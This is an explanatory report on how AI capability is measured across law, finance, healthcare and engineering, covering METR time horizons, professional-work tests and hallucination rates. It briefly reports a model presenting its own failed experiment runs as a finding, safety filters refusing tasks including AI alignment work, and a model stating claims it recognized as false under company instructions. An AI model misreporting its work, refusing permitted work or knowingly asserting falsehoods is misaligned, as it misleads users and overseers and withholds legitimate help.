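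The first row comes from a METR researcher's note on the limits of the method, and the second from Cotra (2026), *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. Cotra, who works at METR, explains that the task set was nearly saturated, with too few hard tasks left to measure the limit of the model's ability. In May 2026, METR warned on its page of current estimates, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that figures above 16 hours were unreliable with those tasks.

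The choice of tasks also affects the estimates. When METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons of the same models on a larger set of tasks in January, GPT-5's estimated horizon rose by 55% and Claude Opus 4.5's by 11%, while those of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%.

The pace of growth is better established than any single time horizon. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) redid the analysis allowing for uncertainty in the human times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. Counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons themselves by 28–47%, and a systematic error as large as the usual difference between one person's time and another's would change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error that affects all tasks equally changes every model's horizon by the same factor, so it doesn't affect the growth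 rate. The estimated growth rate would be wrong if METR had given the harder tasks to stronger professionals, but ErnestScribbler didn't have the data to test for this.

Some doublings of the time horizon can be harder to achieve than others, even when the doubling time is reliable. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed 228 METR tasks and 26 models. They used the data to estimate how difficulty changes with human completion time, rather than assuming that it rises steadily with the logarithm of that time. Difficulty hardly changed between 2 and 30 minutes, and rose fairly steadily elsewhere. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. They add that a steady relationship isn't guaranteed for tasks longer than those tested so far.

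METR's latest results, published on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), suggest that capability depends on the kind of task even within one field. METR added much longer tasks and some that require judgment, and found that some abilities were still improving exponentially, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarizes an MIT Technology Review article. But when models had to design new AI evaluations, METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

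The difference may arise because reinforcement learning relies on tasks whose answers can be checked. If so, "law" or "finance" may be too broad a category for measuring progress, because AI assistants could improve at quite different rates on two tasks in the same law firm. For example, a computer can check whether a spreadsheet balances but has no comparable way to check whether a client should settle a lawsuit.

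METR's own tasks are also tidier than most jobs. They are self-contained, with clear instructions and automatic scoring, and METR compares models with people who have little background on the project, such as new hires. METR found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and that their performance drops substantially when people judge the whole result instead of relying on automatic checks.

### What a 16-hour horizon means for reliability

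A 50% success rate is too low for a drug dose or a tax return, but METR's curve can be used to estimate the length of task on which a model would be more reliable. To reach a success probability p, the 50% horizon has to be halved ln(p/(1 − p))/β times. With β = 0.6, 99% reliability requires ln(99)/0.6 ≈ 7.7 halvings, which shortens the task by a factor of about 200. A model with a 16-hour horizon would therefore reach 99% only on tasks of about 5 minutes or less.

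| Required success rate | Longest task for a model with a 16-hour horizon |
|---|---|
| 50% | 16 hours |
| 80% | 3 hours 15 minutes |
| 90% | 1 hour 15 minutes |
| 95% | 32 minutes |
| 98% | 11 minutes |
| 99% | 5 minutes |

The bottom rows assume the curve holds far from where METR has good data. With a slope of 0.5, the 99% figure would be under 2 minutes, and with 0.7 it would be about 10 minutes. The 99% figure also falls in the range where Nguyen and Fithian found that task length hardly affects difficulty. A real model might exceed 99% success on half-hour tasks, or fall short of it on 2-minute tasks.

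METR doesn't report 99% horizons because they are too hard to measure reliably. One of its researchers estimates that measuring them would take about 300 highly varied tasks for each range of lengths, with far fewer than 1% of them faulty. If 2% of the tasks were impossible because of a mistake in the instructions, even a perfect model would score 98%, and its 99% horizon would come out as zero.

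The success rate also averages over tasks that vary widely in difficulty for the model. METR found that GPT-5, which has a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Running the model again helps only with the mixed group. Users have to work out which group a task belongs to, and they can tell little from its length.

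### Ordinary professional tasks

Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) report in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* that task length matters much less in everyday office work. They took more than 6,000 tasks from the US Department of Labor's catalogue of occupations, keeping only those that involve text and that GPT-4 judged a language model could speed up by at least 10%. Forty-one models produced answers, and workers experienced in the job rated the answers from 1 to 9, where 7 or above meant a manager would accept the work without edits.

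Across all models and tasks, 60% of answers reached that standard. Legal work had the lowest rate of all the job families, at 49.8%, and installation, maintenance and repair had the highest, at 69.0% (on its written tasks only). This is some of the broadest evidence on how ability differs between occupations, and it shows moderate differences. But the averages combine old and new models, and lawyers may grade more strictly than repair technicians.

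The log-odds of success fell by only 0.27 for a task ten times as long, or about 0.08 per doubling of length. METR's typical slope is more than seven times steeper, and 0.08 is well below the 0.25 at which METR considers a time horizon uninformative. The slope is possibly this shallow because long office tasks have fewer steps that depend on one another. A debugging job can fail at any step, but a weak paragraph in a long report needn't spoil the rest. Noise may also explain some of the shallowness, because the workers estimated the task lengths themselves and their ratings were subjective.

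The difference in slope makes growth rates hard to compare. Between the second quarter of 2024 and the third quarter of 2025, the best models' success rate on tasks of about an hour and a half rose from 60% to 70%, a gain of 0.44 in log-odds. At a slope of 0.08 per doubling of task length, that gain equals more than five doublings in 15 months, so Mertens and colleagues report a doubling time of 2.7 months, which is faster than most of METR's. With METR's slope of 0.6, the same gain would be less than one doubling, and the doubling time would be about 20 months.

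The failure rate is more informative for someone handing work to an assistant. Mertens and colleagues estimate that it halves every 2.2 to 2.8 years. They project that by 2030 the best models will do 88–97% of these tasks acceptably, but they call this an upper bound because it assumes progress continues at its recent pace.

In the same study, larger models beat smaller ones mainly on short tasks, while newer models beat older ones by about the same amount on tasks of every length. A scaling law based on model size alone would therefore miss part of the improvement on longer professional work.

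### What goes into a domain score

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models independently, publishes a score for each of the four domains. Its *Capability Indexes Methodology* lists the components of these scores. AA-Omniscience, a test of factual recall, supplies the knowledge questions and the credit for not making up answers. AA-Briefcase tests multi-step office work that requires tools, and HLE-Diamond tests reasoning.

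| Component | Law | Finance | Healthcare | Engineering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domain knowledge | 30% | 25% | 25% | 30% |
| Not making up answers | 15% | 15% | 10% | 0% |
| Office work (AA-Briefcase) | 25% | 30% | 25% | 15% |
| Reasoning (HLE-Diamond) | 15% | 15% | 10% | 20% |
| Long documents | 10% | 5% | 15% | 0% |
| Workflows in business software | 5% | 10% | 15% | 0% |
| Science and coding | 0% | 0% | 0% | 35% |

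Domain knowledge makes up only 25–30% of each score. Even without those questions, up to 65% of the weight in the law and finance indexes falls on tests with the same names. The true overlap is smaller because some of these tests differ in content. In Artificial Analysis' *Legal Index*, both AA-Omniscience parts use only legal questions, and the business-software part covers support and operations, whereas the finance version covers finance workflows. The tests in common are AA-Briefcase, HLE-Diamond and a test of reading long PDFs, which together account for 45% of the weight that the two indexes share.

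Suppose a new model improves by 10 points on each of those three tests but learns no law or accounting. Its legal and finance scores each rise by 5 points. Its healthcare and engineering scores each rise by only 3.5, because those indexes also include AA-Briefcase and HLE-Diamond. Someone looking only at the totals could conclude that the model had improved in law, accounting, medicine and engineering.

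This may be a fair way to score an assistant if lawyers spend much of their time on general office work. Artificial Analysis bases the weights on how often each ability appears in a profession's tasks, but that is a poor measure of how much harm a mistake can do. Avoiding invented drug interactions, doses and guidelines counts for 10% of the healthcare score, while completing workflows in business software counts for 15%. The engineering index gives no separate weight to avoiding invented facts.

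In early December 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Neon led the legal index with 64 at its highest reasoning setting. It scored 63 one setting lower, the same as Claude Fable 5.2 at its maximum setting, so its lead over Fable was no larger than the gap between its own top two settings. Nobody has matched the difficulty of the questions across domains, so a score of 64 in law and 60 in another subject doesn't show that a model is better at law. The score also doesn't measure what share of a lawyer's work the model can do. A law firm worried about invented cases would learn more from the separate score for not making up answers.

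## How often does an assistant's work meet a professional standard?

On self-contained office tasks, expert graders rated the best models' work at least as good as a professional's about three times out of four. On other tests of professional work, the best scores are 30%, 19% and 4%. Differences between the models explain little of this gap. The tests differ in how much context the prompt supplies, how long the task is, and whether a nearly right answer gets partial credit.

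Several organizations have built tests that set professional tasks in many fields at once. OpenAI created GDPval. The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, and Scale AI, a data company, created the Remote Labor Index. Mercor, which recruits experts to write and grade material for AI developers, built APEX and its successor, APEX-Agents. SemiAnalysis, a firm that sells research on the AI industry, runs GDPx. In the table, the APEX figures come from Fennelly, Vidgen and colleagues (2025), in *The AI Productivity Index (APEX)*, the GDPx figures from Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, and the rest from Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*

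| Test | Tasks | Grading | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | 1,320, by experts in 44 occupations | Experts judge whether the work is as good as a professional's | 74%, GPT-5.2 Pro, February 2026 |
| Remote Labor Index | 240 real freelance projects | Experts judge whether the work is as good as the freelancer's | 4%, Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 |
| APEX | 200, by bankers, consultants, lawyers and doctors | Three AI judges count the rubric criteria met | 64.2%, GPT-5, August 2025 |
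| APEX-Agents | 480, by bankers, consultants and corporate lawyers | An AI judge checks the result against a rubric | 30%, Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 |
| GDPx | 206, made with 14 data companies | Pass or fail in law and finance | 19.3%, GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026 |

### Comparison with an expert's work

For *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues recruited professionals with an average of 14 years' experience, among them lawyers, nurses, financial analysts and mechanical engineers. They turned their own past work into tasks, each with a request, any reference files and the finished product. The tasks take a professional seven hours on average. Other experts in the same occupation then compared unlabelled versions from the model and the professional, and chose the better one or called a tie. A single comparison took more than an hour.

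In the first results, from 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 led with 47.6% wins and ties. By February 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 74%, with 60% wins and 14% ties. Because ties count in the model's favor, parity is above 50%. Two equally good professionals who tied 14% of the time would each win 43% and so score 57%, well below GPT-5.2 Pro's 74%.

A win still doesn't show that the work was acceptable. The grader only decides which of two documents is better, so a model can win against hurried work or lose narrowly to excellent work. Experts also agreed with each other only 71% of the time, and they may sometimes have guessed which document came from a model, because Claude often wrote in the first person and OpenAI's models often used em dashes.

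Some of the early gap came from presentation. Patwardhan and colleagues found that models lost most often because they hadn't fully followed the instructions. Prompting GPT-5 to check its work, together with changes to the harness, raised its win rate by 5 percentage points and cut the share of PowerPoint files with egregious formatting errors from 86% to 64%.

More recent results compare models with each other rather than with professionals. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that, on its adaptation of GDPval, GPT-6 Astra scored about 45 Elo points below the older GPT-5.6 Sol. A lead of that size ordinarily means winning about 56% of the time. Yet Astra beat Sol on two other office tests. It also took only 24 turns per GDPval task, compared with Sol's 45, so it may have stopped working too soon.

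The Remote Labor Index uses almost the same grading method as GDPval, but the best score on it in February 2026 was 4%. Its projects took freelancers 29 hours on average and mostly have visual results, such as a 3D model of a set of earbuds with five product animations. Brand and Burnham point out that the models had to work without standard programs such as Photoshop. The low score therefore partly reflects the tools the models were given, and it is weak evidence of how well a model would draft a contract.

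### Rubrics written by experts

For APEX, 76 bankers, consultants, lawyers and primary-care doctors wrote tasks that take an expert 3.5 hours on average, and supplied the documents needed to do them. They also wrote a rubric for each task, with an average of 29 criteria. The criteria for one task, about the copyright in a late musician's albums, include writing the answer as a legal memorandum, keeping it under 1,500 words, and concluding that the copyright first belonged to the musician.

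Three models grade each answer, and a criterion counts as met if at least two of them mark it as met. Experts who graded one model's answers agreed with this panel on 89% of criteria overall, but on only 84.3% in law and 85.7% in medicine. Fennelly and colleagues also ran every model three times on each task, and the highest and lowest scores differed by about 12 points on average. A user who asks once could therefore get noticeably better or worse work than the published score suggests.

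Scale AI's PRBench (2025) applies the same approach to law and finance alone, with 1,100 tasks written by 182 professionals. On its hardest tasks, the best models scored 39% in finance and 37% in law.

APEX-Agents is closer to office work. The model gets a file system and must find the relevant documents among duplicates, half-finished projects and another client's papers. In one task, it must decide whether the data exposed in a breach counts as personal data under European law, and the same folders contain articles on other countries' privacy laws.

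Mercor used models to help make the APEX-Agents tasks harder, so the fall from 64% on APEX to 30% on APEX-Agents doesn't mean that models got worse, and the 30% isn't the share of a lawyer's ordinary assignments that a model can do. Brand and Burnham also suspect that the set-up held the models back by giving them 79 separate tools to manage, many of which only wrapped software the models could already use.

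### Partial credit and all-or-nothing grading

The musician's memorandum has 22 criteria. A model that meets all of them except the one about who first owned the copyright scores 21 out of 22, or 95%, with partial credit and zero with all-or-nothing grading. A law firm would probably agree with the zero, since the client wanted to know about ownership. A model that gets the law right but fails the length criterion by writing 1,600 words receives the same scores, although a partner could fix its memo in ten minutes.

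AA-Briefcase tests models on long projects that involve searching through thousands of emails, chat messages and meeting transcripts. According to The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work*, Claude Fable 5 met a larger share of the criteria than any other model, but met all of them on only 3% of the 91 tasks. On 31 tasks, no model met even half of the criteria.

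All-or-nothing grading also magnifies the grader's mistakes. If a judge wrongly fails 2% of the criteria that an answer meets, a flawless answer to a task with 29 criteria passes about 56% of the time. Partial credit is much less sensitive to these mistakes, which makes it better for comparing models. But a user who can't check the work needs to know how often all of it is right.

### GDPx and safety filters

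GDPx grades this strictly in law and finance, on tasks that Kan and colleagues call extremely difficult. It covers eleven fields, including chip design, hardware design, software engineering and biology, but not medical practice. When SemiAnalysis launched it on 1 November 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 12%. By 26 November, GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 19.3% and Claude Fable 5.2 reached 16.4%.

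Safety filters lowered both of those scores. They sometimes block tasks in cybersecurity, biology and AI alignment, and a blocked task scores zero. SemiAnalysis therefore publishes a second ranking that leaves out those three fields and gives partial credit in law and finance. Because the second ranking differs in both ways, readers can't tell from the two rankings how much the filters lowered the scores.

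Results for an earlier model, Claude Fable 5, give some idea of how much refusals can affect scores. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports results from the testing company Vals AI, which sent any question Fable refused to the older Claude Opus 4.8. Counting refusals as failures instead lowered Fable's overall score only from 75.14% to 74.92%, but its score on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, fell from 93.18% to 55.56%. The lower GPQA score is more relevant to someone choosing an assistant without this fallback, because the filters are part of what they would be using, though it is a poor measure of what the model knows.

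SemiAnalysis has a commercial interest in these results. It published them in a post for paying subscribers and advertises the test's difficulty as its most notable feature, so it has a reason to prefer tasks that models fail. The 19.3% figure is therefore more useful for ranking models than for estimating how much professional work they can do. OpenAI also has an interest in GDPval, although the first GDPval results ranked a competitor's model highest.

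### OpenAI's claim and Epoch's office tasks

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November 2026. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* includes the heading "Professional outputs that match industry standards". Riley (2026) explains in *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6.2 Astra for professional work* that OpenAI trained the model to make slides, spreadsheets and documents that follow the conventions of fields such as law, finance and accounting. The model can copy a slide template down to the exact font size. The claim about matching industry standards is mostly about form, and a spreadsheet that follows every convention can still value a company wrongly.

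The evidence on substance that Riley reports mainly compares GPT-6.2 Astra with other models. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of multistep professional work, it scored 5.2 points above GPT-6 Astra and 5.5 above Claude Fable 5.2. A 5-point lead doesn't show how good either model is, since two poor models could differ by that much. The much older GPT-5.5 passed 23.8% of the tasks. Snorkel AI, which helped to fund the test, describes the tasks as having verifiable outcomes, so the test leaves out work whose quality is a matter of judgment.

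Some early users were also less impressed than one would expect from the scores. *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Keverenge, 2026) reports complaints that the models got stuck in unproductive loops, stopped before finishing tasks and gave confusing replies. OpenAI responded that some reviewers had missed last-minute improvements, but accepted that the experience could be better.

GPT-6.2 Astra was also among the models that fell short of Epoch AI's staff standard when Hong tried them on Epoch's own work. The first round of that test, in October 2026, had 11 tasks in five areas, including graphic design, short research reports and interactive data tools (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Each of six models got roughly the context a new employee would have, plus its own workspace and Google account. It had one attempt at each task, with no human help.

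Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest, meeting 65% of the rubric items on average. Yet *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the work on every task would have been rejected or revised if a person had submitted it. The 65% includes partial credit, while a manager deciding whether to publish a report applies something closer to all-or-nothing grading, under which the same work would have scored zero.

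A score of 65% can leave a person with more than 35% of the work, because models may have met the easier items and missed the harder ones. For example, they proposed promising research directions but struggled to turn them into usable experiments. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra limited the length of responses so tightly that 22% of runs produced no answer. It then presented those failures as an important finding about the models it was testing. Someone correcting the report would have to notice the mistake, rerun the experiment and rewrite the conclusion, which could easily take longer than doing the parts that Astra got right.

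The finding that models failed every task partly reflects how Epoch chose the tasks. It had removed one, making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 usually did it acceptably at the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work. A test that drops tasks once models master them will always consist of tasks they fail. Results on eleven tasks from one research organization also can't establish how often a model's work would satisfy an accountant or a hospital.

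### Tasks that need judgment or unwritten context

The models did best on clearly defined work such as coding and data analysis, and worst where they had to pick up a pattern from examples or use judgment. Given many examples of Epoch's graphics, Fable 5.1 still produced a chart cluttered with information, while one of Epoch's designers made a simple one. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) describes a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones.

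Part of the reason is that reinforcement learning is inexpensive on verifiable tasks, and these tasks keep an advantage after training. A model writing a program can run it, read the error message and try again, perhaps dozens of times, before anyone sees the result. It gets no error message when a chart is too crowded or a legal memo spends three pages on a point the client doesn't care about, so it has to detect these problems without that feedback.

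An assistant may also lack context that a professional would have. A lawyer may know that a client will never accept a certain clause because of a dispute five years ago, even though nobody wrote this down. GDPval avoids this problem by putting everything the model needs into the prompt and files, and Patwardhan and colleagues found that performance dropped when they supplied less. Even written context is hard to use when it is scattered. On AA-Briefcase, weaker models overlooked files or produced unusable results, while stronger ones met the obvious requirements but missed details that could be found only by combining several sources.

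GDPval suggests that context may matter more than whether the grading is subjective. Its graders considered style, structure and relevance as well as correctness, and still preferred GPT-5.2 Pro's work to the professional's 60% of the time. That result would be surprising if taste and judgment were the main obstacle. But a detailed request also removes much of the need for judgment, since its writer has already decided what the document should contain.

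An assistant can also fail when its goal is precise. MBABench 2.0 is a set of 101 expert-written tasks in which AI models build financial models in spreadsheets. Snorkel AI lists a pass rate of 15.8% for OpenAI's Astra when it ran in the coding agent Codex, twice the 7.9% for the same model in ChatGPT.

*Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (Mollick, 2026) makes the best case against a sharp divide. Mollick, a professor of entrepreneurship, considers Claude Fable 5.2 almost as good as most human experts at most intellectual work on a computer, and says its remaining weaknesses are no longer about simple errors. He asked it to start a business, an open-ended task whose result no computer could have scored. It screened 22 ideas, read public agendas from 201 local governments, and designed a newsletter telling equipment salespeople about planned parks and water projects. Mollick would have been impressed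 to get the plan from a team of MBA students at the end of a semester.

He stopped before finding out whether the business could make money, so the test covers only the plan. He also chose the tasks and judged the results himself, knowing that they came from a model. He found the same weakness as Epoch did. When he asked Fable to recreate a famously hard literature course taught by the poet W. H. Auden, it produced an accurate but joyless website with tests, then a childish game with bells to ring. Its readings of the poems' rhythm and word choice were confident but ignored what Auden had said about them.

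The model fixed each problem within minutes once Mollick had pointed it out, but it noticed none of them itself. In GDPval, the Remote Labor Index, APEX-Agents and Epoch's tasks, a model gets one request and no feedback, so the scores probably underestimate what an expert can get from an assistant in an afternoon. A tenant who asks for a letter to a landlord may be no better than the model at seeing what is wrong with it, so these single-attempt scores are a more realistic guide for them.

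## Does an assistant know when it does not know, and does this vary by domain?

Some models are far better than others at recognizing what they don't know, and the model with the most correct answers is not the best at it. In December 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 correctly answered 79% of a set of hard factual questions, more than any other model, but gave wrong answers to more than half of the rest, compared with only 4% for two of Google's Gemini 4 models. In late 2025, different models led in law, health and business, but the published scores don't show whether models recognize their limits better in one domain than in another.

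These figures come from AA-Omniscience, Artificial Analysis' test of factual recall. They matter most for people who can't check an answer themselves. A pharmacist may notice a wrong dose, but a patient depends on the assistant to flag uncertainty.

### How the test works

The original version of *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six domains: business; health; law; software engineering; science, engineering and mathematics; and humanities and social sciences. Business is the closest match to finance, which has no domain of its own.

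A program built on OpenAI's GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative sources, then revised or discarded the ambiguous ones. The questions are meant to be hard enough that only an expert would know the answers. One question is what the heating value of coal coke is, in million Btu per short ton to one decimal place. Another is which county contained the 79-acre farm at issue in a 1963 Arkansas Supreme Court case.

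The model answers from memory, without search or other tools. It is instructed to give only the answer, and to say so if it doesn't know, because that is better than a wrong answer. A second model then compares the reply with the reference answer and puts the reply in one of four categories. For the coal coke question, "24.8" is correct, "25" is partly correct, "28.0" is incorrect, and a reply in which the model says it isn't certain counts as not attempted.

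If c, p, i and a are the numbers of correct, partly correct, incorrect and unattempted answers, the three measures are:

accuracy = c / (c + p + i + a)

hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)

net score = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)

The net score runs from −100 to 100. Each wrong answer cancels a right one, and declining to answer leaves the score unchanged. On an ordinary exam, a model should always guess, because a guess might be right and a wrong answer scores no lower than a blank. Under the net score, an answer with probability q of being right is worth q − (1 − q) = 2q − 1 on average, so the model should answer only if its answer is more than 50% likely to be right. Jackson and colleagues cite Kalai and colleagues, who argue that models keep hallucinating partly because most tests reward guessing.

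### Results from 2025 and 2026

Figures marked "about" in the table are calculated from published figures. The last column leaves out unanswered questions and partly correct answers, and gives the share of the remaining answers that were correct.

| Model and date | Accuracy | Wrong, of all questions | Hallucination rate | Net score | Right when it answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.1 Opus, November 2025 | 36% | about 31% | 48% | 4.8 | about 54% |
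| Grok 4, November 2025 | 39% | about 39% | 64% | just above 0 | about 50% |
| GPT-5 (high), November 2025 | 39% | about 49% | 81% | about −10 | about 44% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku, November 2025 | 16% | about 22% | 26% | about −6 | about 42% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (max), September 2026 | 67.2% | about 24% | 72.6% | 43 | about 74% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (max), December 2026, version 1.1 | 79% | about 12% | about 57% | 67 | about 87% |

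A low hallucination rate does not mean that a model's answers are usually right. Claude 4.5 Haiku had the lowest rate of any model at launch because it declined so many questions, but when it did answer, it was wrong more often than right. Fable 5.1 had a much higher rate, but about three-quarters of its answers were right. The last column is more useful for deciding whether to trust an answer the model has given.

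In November 2025, only three of the 36 models had a net score above zero, so a model that declined every question would have come fourth. GPT-5 would have scored about 10 points higher by doing so, despite instructions that declining was better than being wrong.

On the same version of the test, Artificial Analysis later gave GPT-6 Astra a net score of 44 and Fable 5.1 a score of 43. Fable 5.2's 67 isn't directly comparable because it comes from version 1.1, which has 3,000 questions. For that version, Artificial Analysis removed saturated questions and 600 that it had already published, added new ones, and corrected ambiguous or incorrect ones. Most models score lower on version 1.1, so easier questions don't explain Fable 5.2's higher score.

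### The arithmetic behind Fable 5.2's rate

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* gives Fable 5.2 an accuracy of 79% and a net score of 67, which is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. This means it answered about 12% of questions wrongly and declined or was partly correct on about 9%. When it didn't get a question right, it therefore gave a wrong answer about 57% of the time. Because the published figures are rounded, that rate could be anywhere from about 51% to 63%.

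The same method can be checked on the previous model, Fable 5.1, for which Artificial Analysis (2026) published more precise figures. Fable 5.1 answered 67.2% of the questions correctly and had a hallucination rate of 72.6% on the other 32.8%, so it answered 23.8% of all questions wrongly. Subtracting 23.8 from 67.2 gives a net score of 43.4, which rounds to the published 43. The older Fable 5 had an accuracy of 65.4% and a hallucination rate of 63.6%, which also gives 43.4, and Artificial Analysis describes the two models' scores as level.

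Fable 5.1 scores the same as Fable 5 but attempts more questions. Out of 1,000, it would get about 18 more right and about 18 more wrong. The newer model might therefore suit a student revising for a quiz better than a nurse checking doses.

The Fable scores also partly reflect another model's answers, because Artificial Analysis, like Vals AI, uses a fallback model for questions that Anthropic's safety filters flag. When Artificial Analysis (2026) tested Fable 5 in June, the fallback handled about 8% of tasks across its general index, mostly scientific questions.

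Hallucination rates are also hard to compare because each model's rate covers a different set of questions. The rate for Fable 5.2 covers the 21% of questions that were hardest for that model, while the rate for Claude 4.5 Haiku covered 84% of an easier test. Mistakes in the reference answers distort the rate too. Suppose 2% of the reference answers are wrong and a model knows every fact. Its accuracy would be 98%, but its hallucination rate would be 100%, because it would answer the other 2% of questions and be marked wrong on all of them.

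### How much a wrong answer should cost

The two models with a 4% hallucination rate are Gemini 4 Carbon at its medium reasoning setting and Gemini 4 Argon at its high setting. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* reports 54% accuracy and an 88% hallucination rate for Google's earlier Gemini 3 Pro Preview, which means it answered about 40% of all questions wrongly. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) attributes part of Argon's improvement on the general index to lower hallucination.

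A model can reach a 4% hallucination rate by declining nearly every question, but Gemini 4 Carbon probably doesn't do this. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) ranked it first on AA-Omniscience in October, at its high setting. In December, Fable 5.2 held the top three places at different reasoning settings, with net scores of 67, 65 and 64. A model with a 4% hallucination rate and a net score no higher than 64 can't have an accuracy above about 66%, so the two Gemini models must answer fewer questions correctly than Fable 5.2.

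Which is better depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. The next table compares Fable 5.2 with a hypothetical cautious model that has 60% accuracy and a 4% hallucination rate, so it answers 1.6% of questions wrongly. Each right answer earns one point, and the penalty for a wrong one varies.

| Penalty for a wrong answer | Fable 5.2 | Cautious model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point, as in AA-Omniscience | 67 | 58 |
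| 2 points | 55 | 57 |
| 5 points | 19 | 52 |
| 10 points | −41 | 44 |

The cautious model overtakes Fable 5.2 once the penalty for a wrong answer is slightly less than twice the reward for a right one. If a right answer scores 1 point and a wrong one loses k points, a model should answer only when its chance of being right is above k/(k + 1). That threshold is 50% for a penalty of 1 and 91% for a penalty of 10. Jackson and colleagues suggest that a future version could halve the penalty, so that a model that declines every question would no longer rank so highly. That would lower the threshold from 50% to 33%, which might be acceptable for trivia but is hard to defend for questions about drug interactions.

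### Larger models know more but don't always guess less

Among models whose parameters are public, accuracy rises clearly with size, which fits the earlier evidence that larger models recall more rare facts. The hallucination rate does not consistently rise or fall with size. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025) found that Meta's Llama 3.1, with 405 billion parameters, had a better net score than larger versions of the Chinese model Kimi K2 because its hallucination rate was only 51%. In December 2026, LFM3-1.7B, a tiny model by current standards, had a hallucination rate of 8%, the lowest after the two Gemini models.

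A low rate doesn't make a tiny model a reliable source of facts. If LFM3-1.7B got 5% of the questions right, a rate of 8% would mean it got 7.6% wrong, more than it got right. The model might still be useful with a search tool, since a model that can detect when it lacks an answer can look it up. Jackson and colleagues make a similar suggestion about small models that guess less.

How often a model guesses when uncertain also changes between versions of the same series, without steady improvement. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* reports that Opus 5's hallucination rate rose to 50% because it answered more often when uncertain. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1, from the series whose public version is Fable, declined factual questions less often than Mythos 5. It gave more right answers and more wrong ones, and its net score was slightly lower. A hospital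 that tested one version would therefore need to repeat the test after an update, even if the new version had more medical knowledge.

### Differences between domains

In November 2025, Claude 4.1 Opus had the best net scores in law, software engineering, and the humanities and social sciences. GPT-5.1 led in business, and Grok 4 led both in health and in science, engineering and mathematics. Weaker models' rankings also varied by domain. Grok 4 Fast, for example, came seventh in science, engineering and mathematics but sixteenth overall. Jackson and colleagues conclude that people should choose a model by its results in the domain where they need it.

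The advice is sensible, but the leads may have been small, because the best three models' overall scores all fell between 0 and 4.8. Version 1.1 also has fewer questions per domain. If its 3,000 questions were divided evenly, each domain would have 500, and a score like Fable 5.2's would have a margin of error of about 6 points. A 2- or 3-point lead in law would then be weak evidence that one model has more legal knowledge than another.

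The domain results also combine knowledge with willingness to guess. Two models could each have a net score of 40 in health, even if one gets 50% right and 10% wrong and declines the rest, while the other gets 68% right and 28% wrong. The second gives nearly three times as many wrong answers, but the domain score is the same. Claude Fable 5 combined high knowledge with frequent guessing. *Behold Mythos! Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* reports that in June 2026 the model ranked first for accuracy but fifteenth for avoiding hallucinations.

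Artificial Analysis colors its current domain chart separately for each domain, from that domain's lowest score to its highest. The colors therefore show which models do best on legal questions, but not whether models know law better than medicine. Neither the raw scores nor the domain indexes that reuse them can settle that, because the questions may be harder in some domains than in others.

### Stated confidence

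When an assistant is unsure, it can give an answer with a stated confidence, such as 60%, instead of declining. Its confidence is well calibrated if about 60% of the answers it gives at that level are right, and the same holds at every other confidence level.

A model can be well calibrated overall but poorly calibrated in each domain. Suppose a model assigns 80% confidence to each of 100 answers about software and 100 about tax, and gets 95 of the software answers and 65 of the tax answers right. Its confidence matches its overall accuracy, since 80% of the 200 answers are right. But it is underconfident about software, so a programmer would check its answers more than necessary, and overconfident about tax, so a taxpayer would trust it too much.

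AA-Omniscience can't detect this, because it doesn't ask models how confident they are in their answers. If a model says it doesn't know but names two likely candidates, the grader counts the question as not attempted, even if one of them is right. HLE-Diamond, the reasoning and knowledge test in Artificial Analysis' general index, asks for a confidence score with each answer, but Artificial Analysis reports only how many answers are correct.

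A model may also recognize that a claim is false and still make it. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 was more likely than other recent Claude models to do this when a company's standing instructions called for it and the model judged the harm to be low. A test with neutral instructions can't show how an assistant will behave under a company's instructions.

### Search, conversation and consequences

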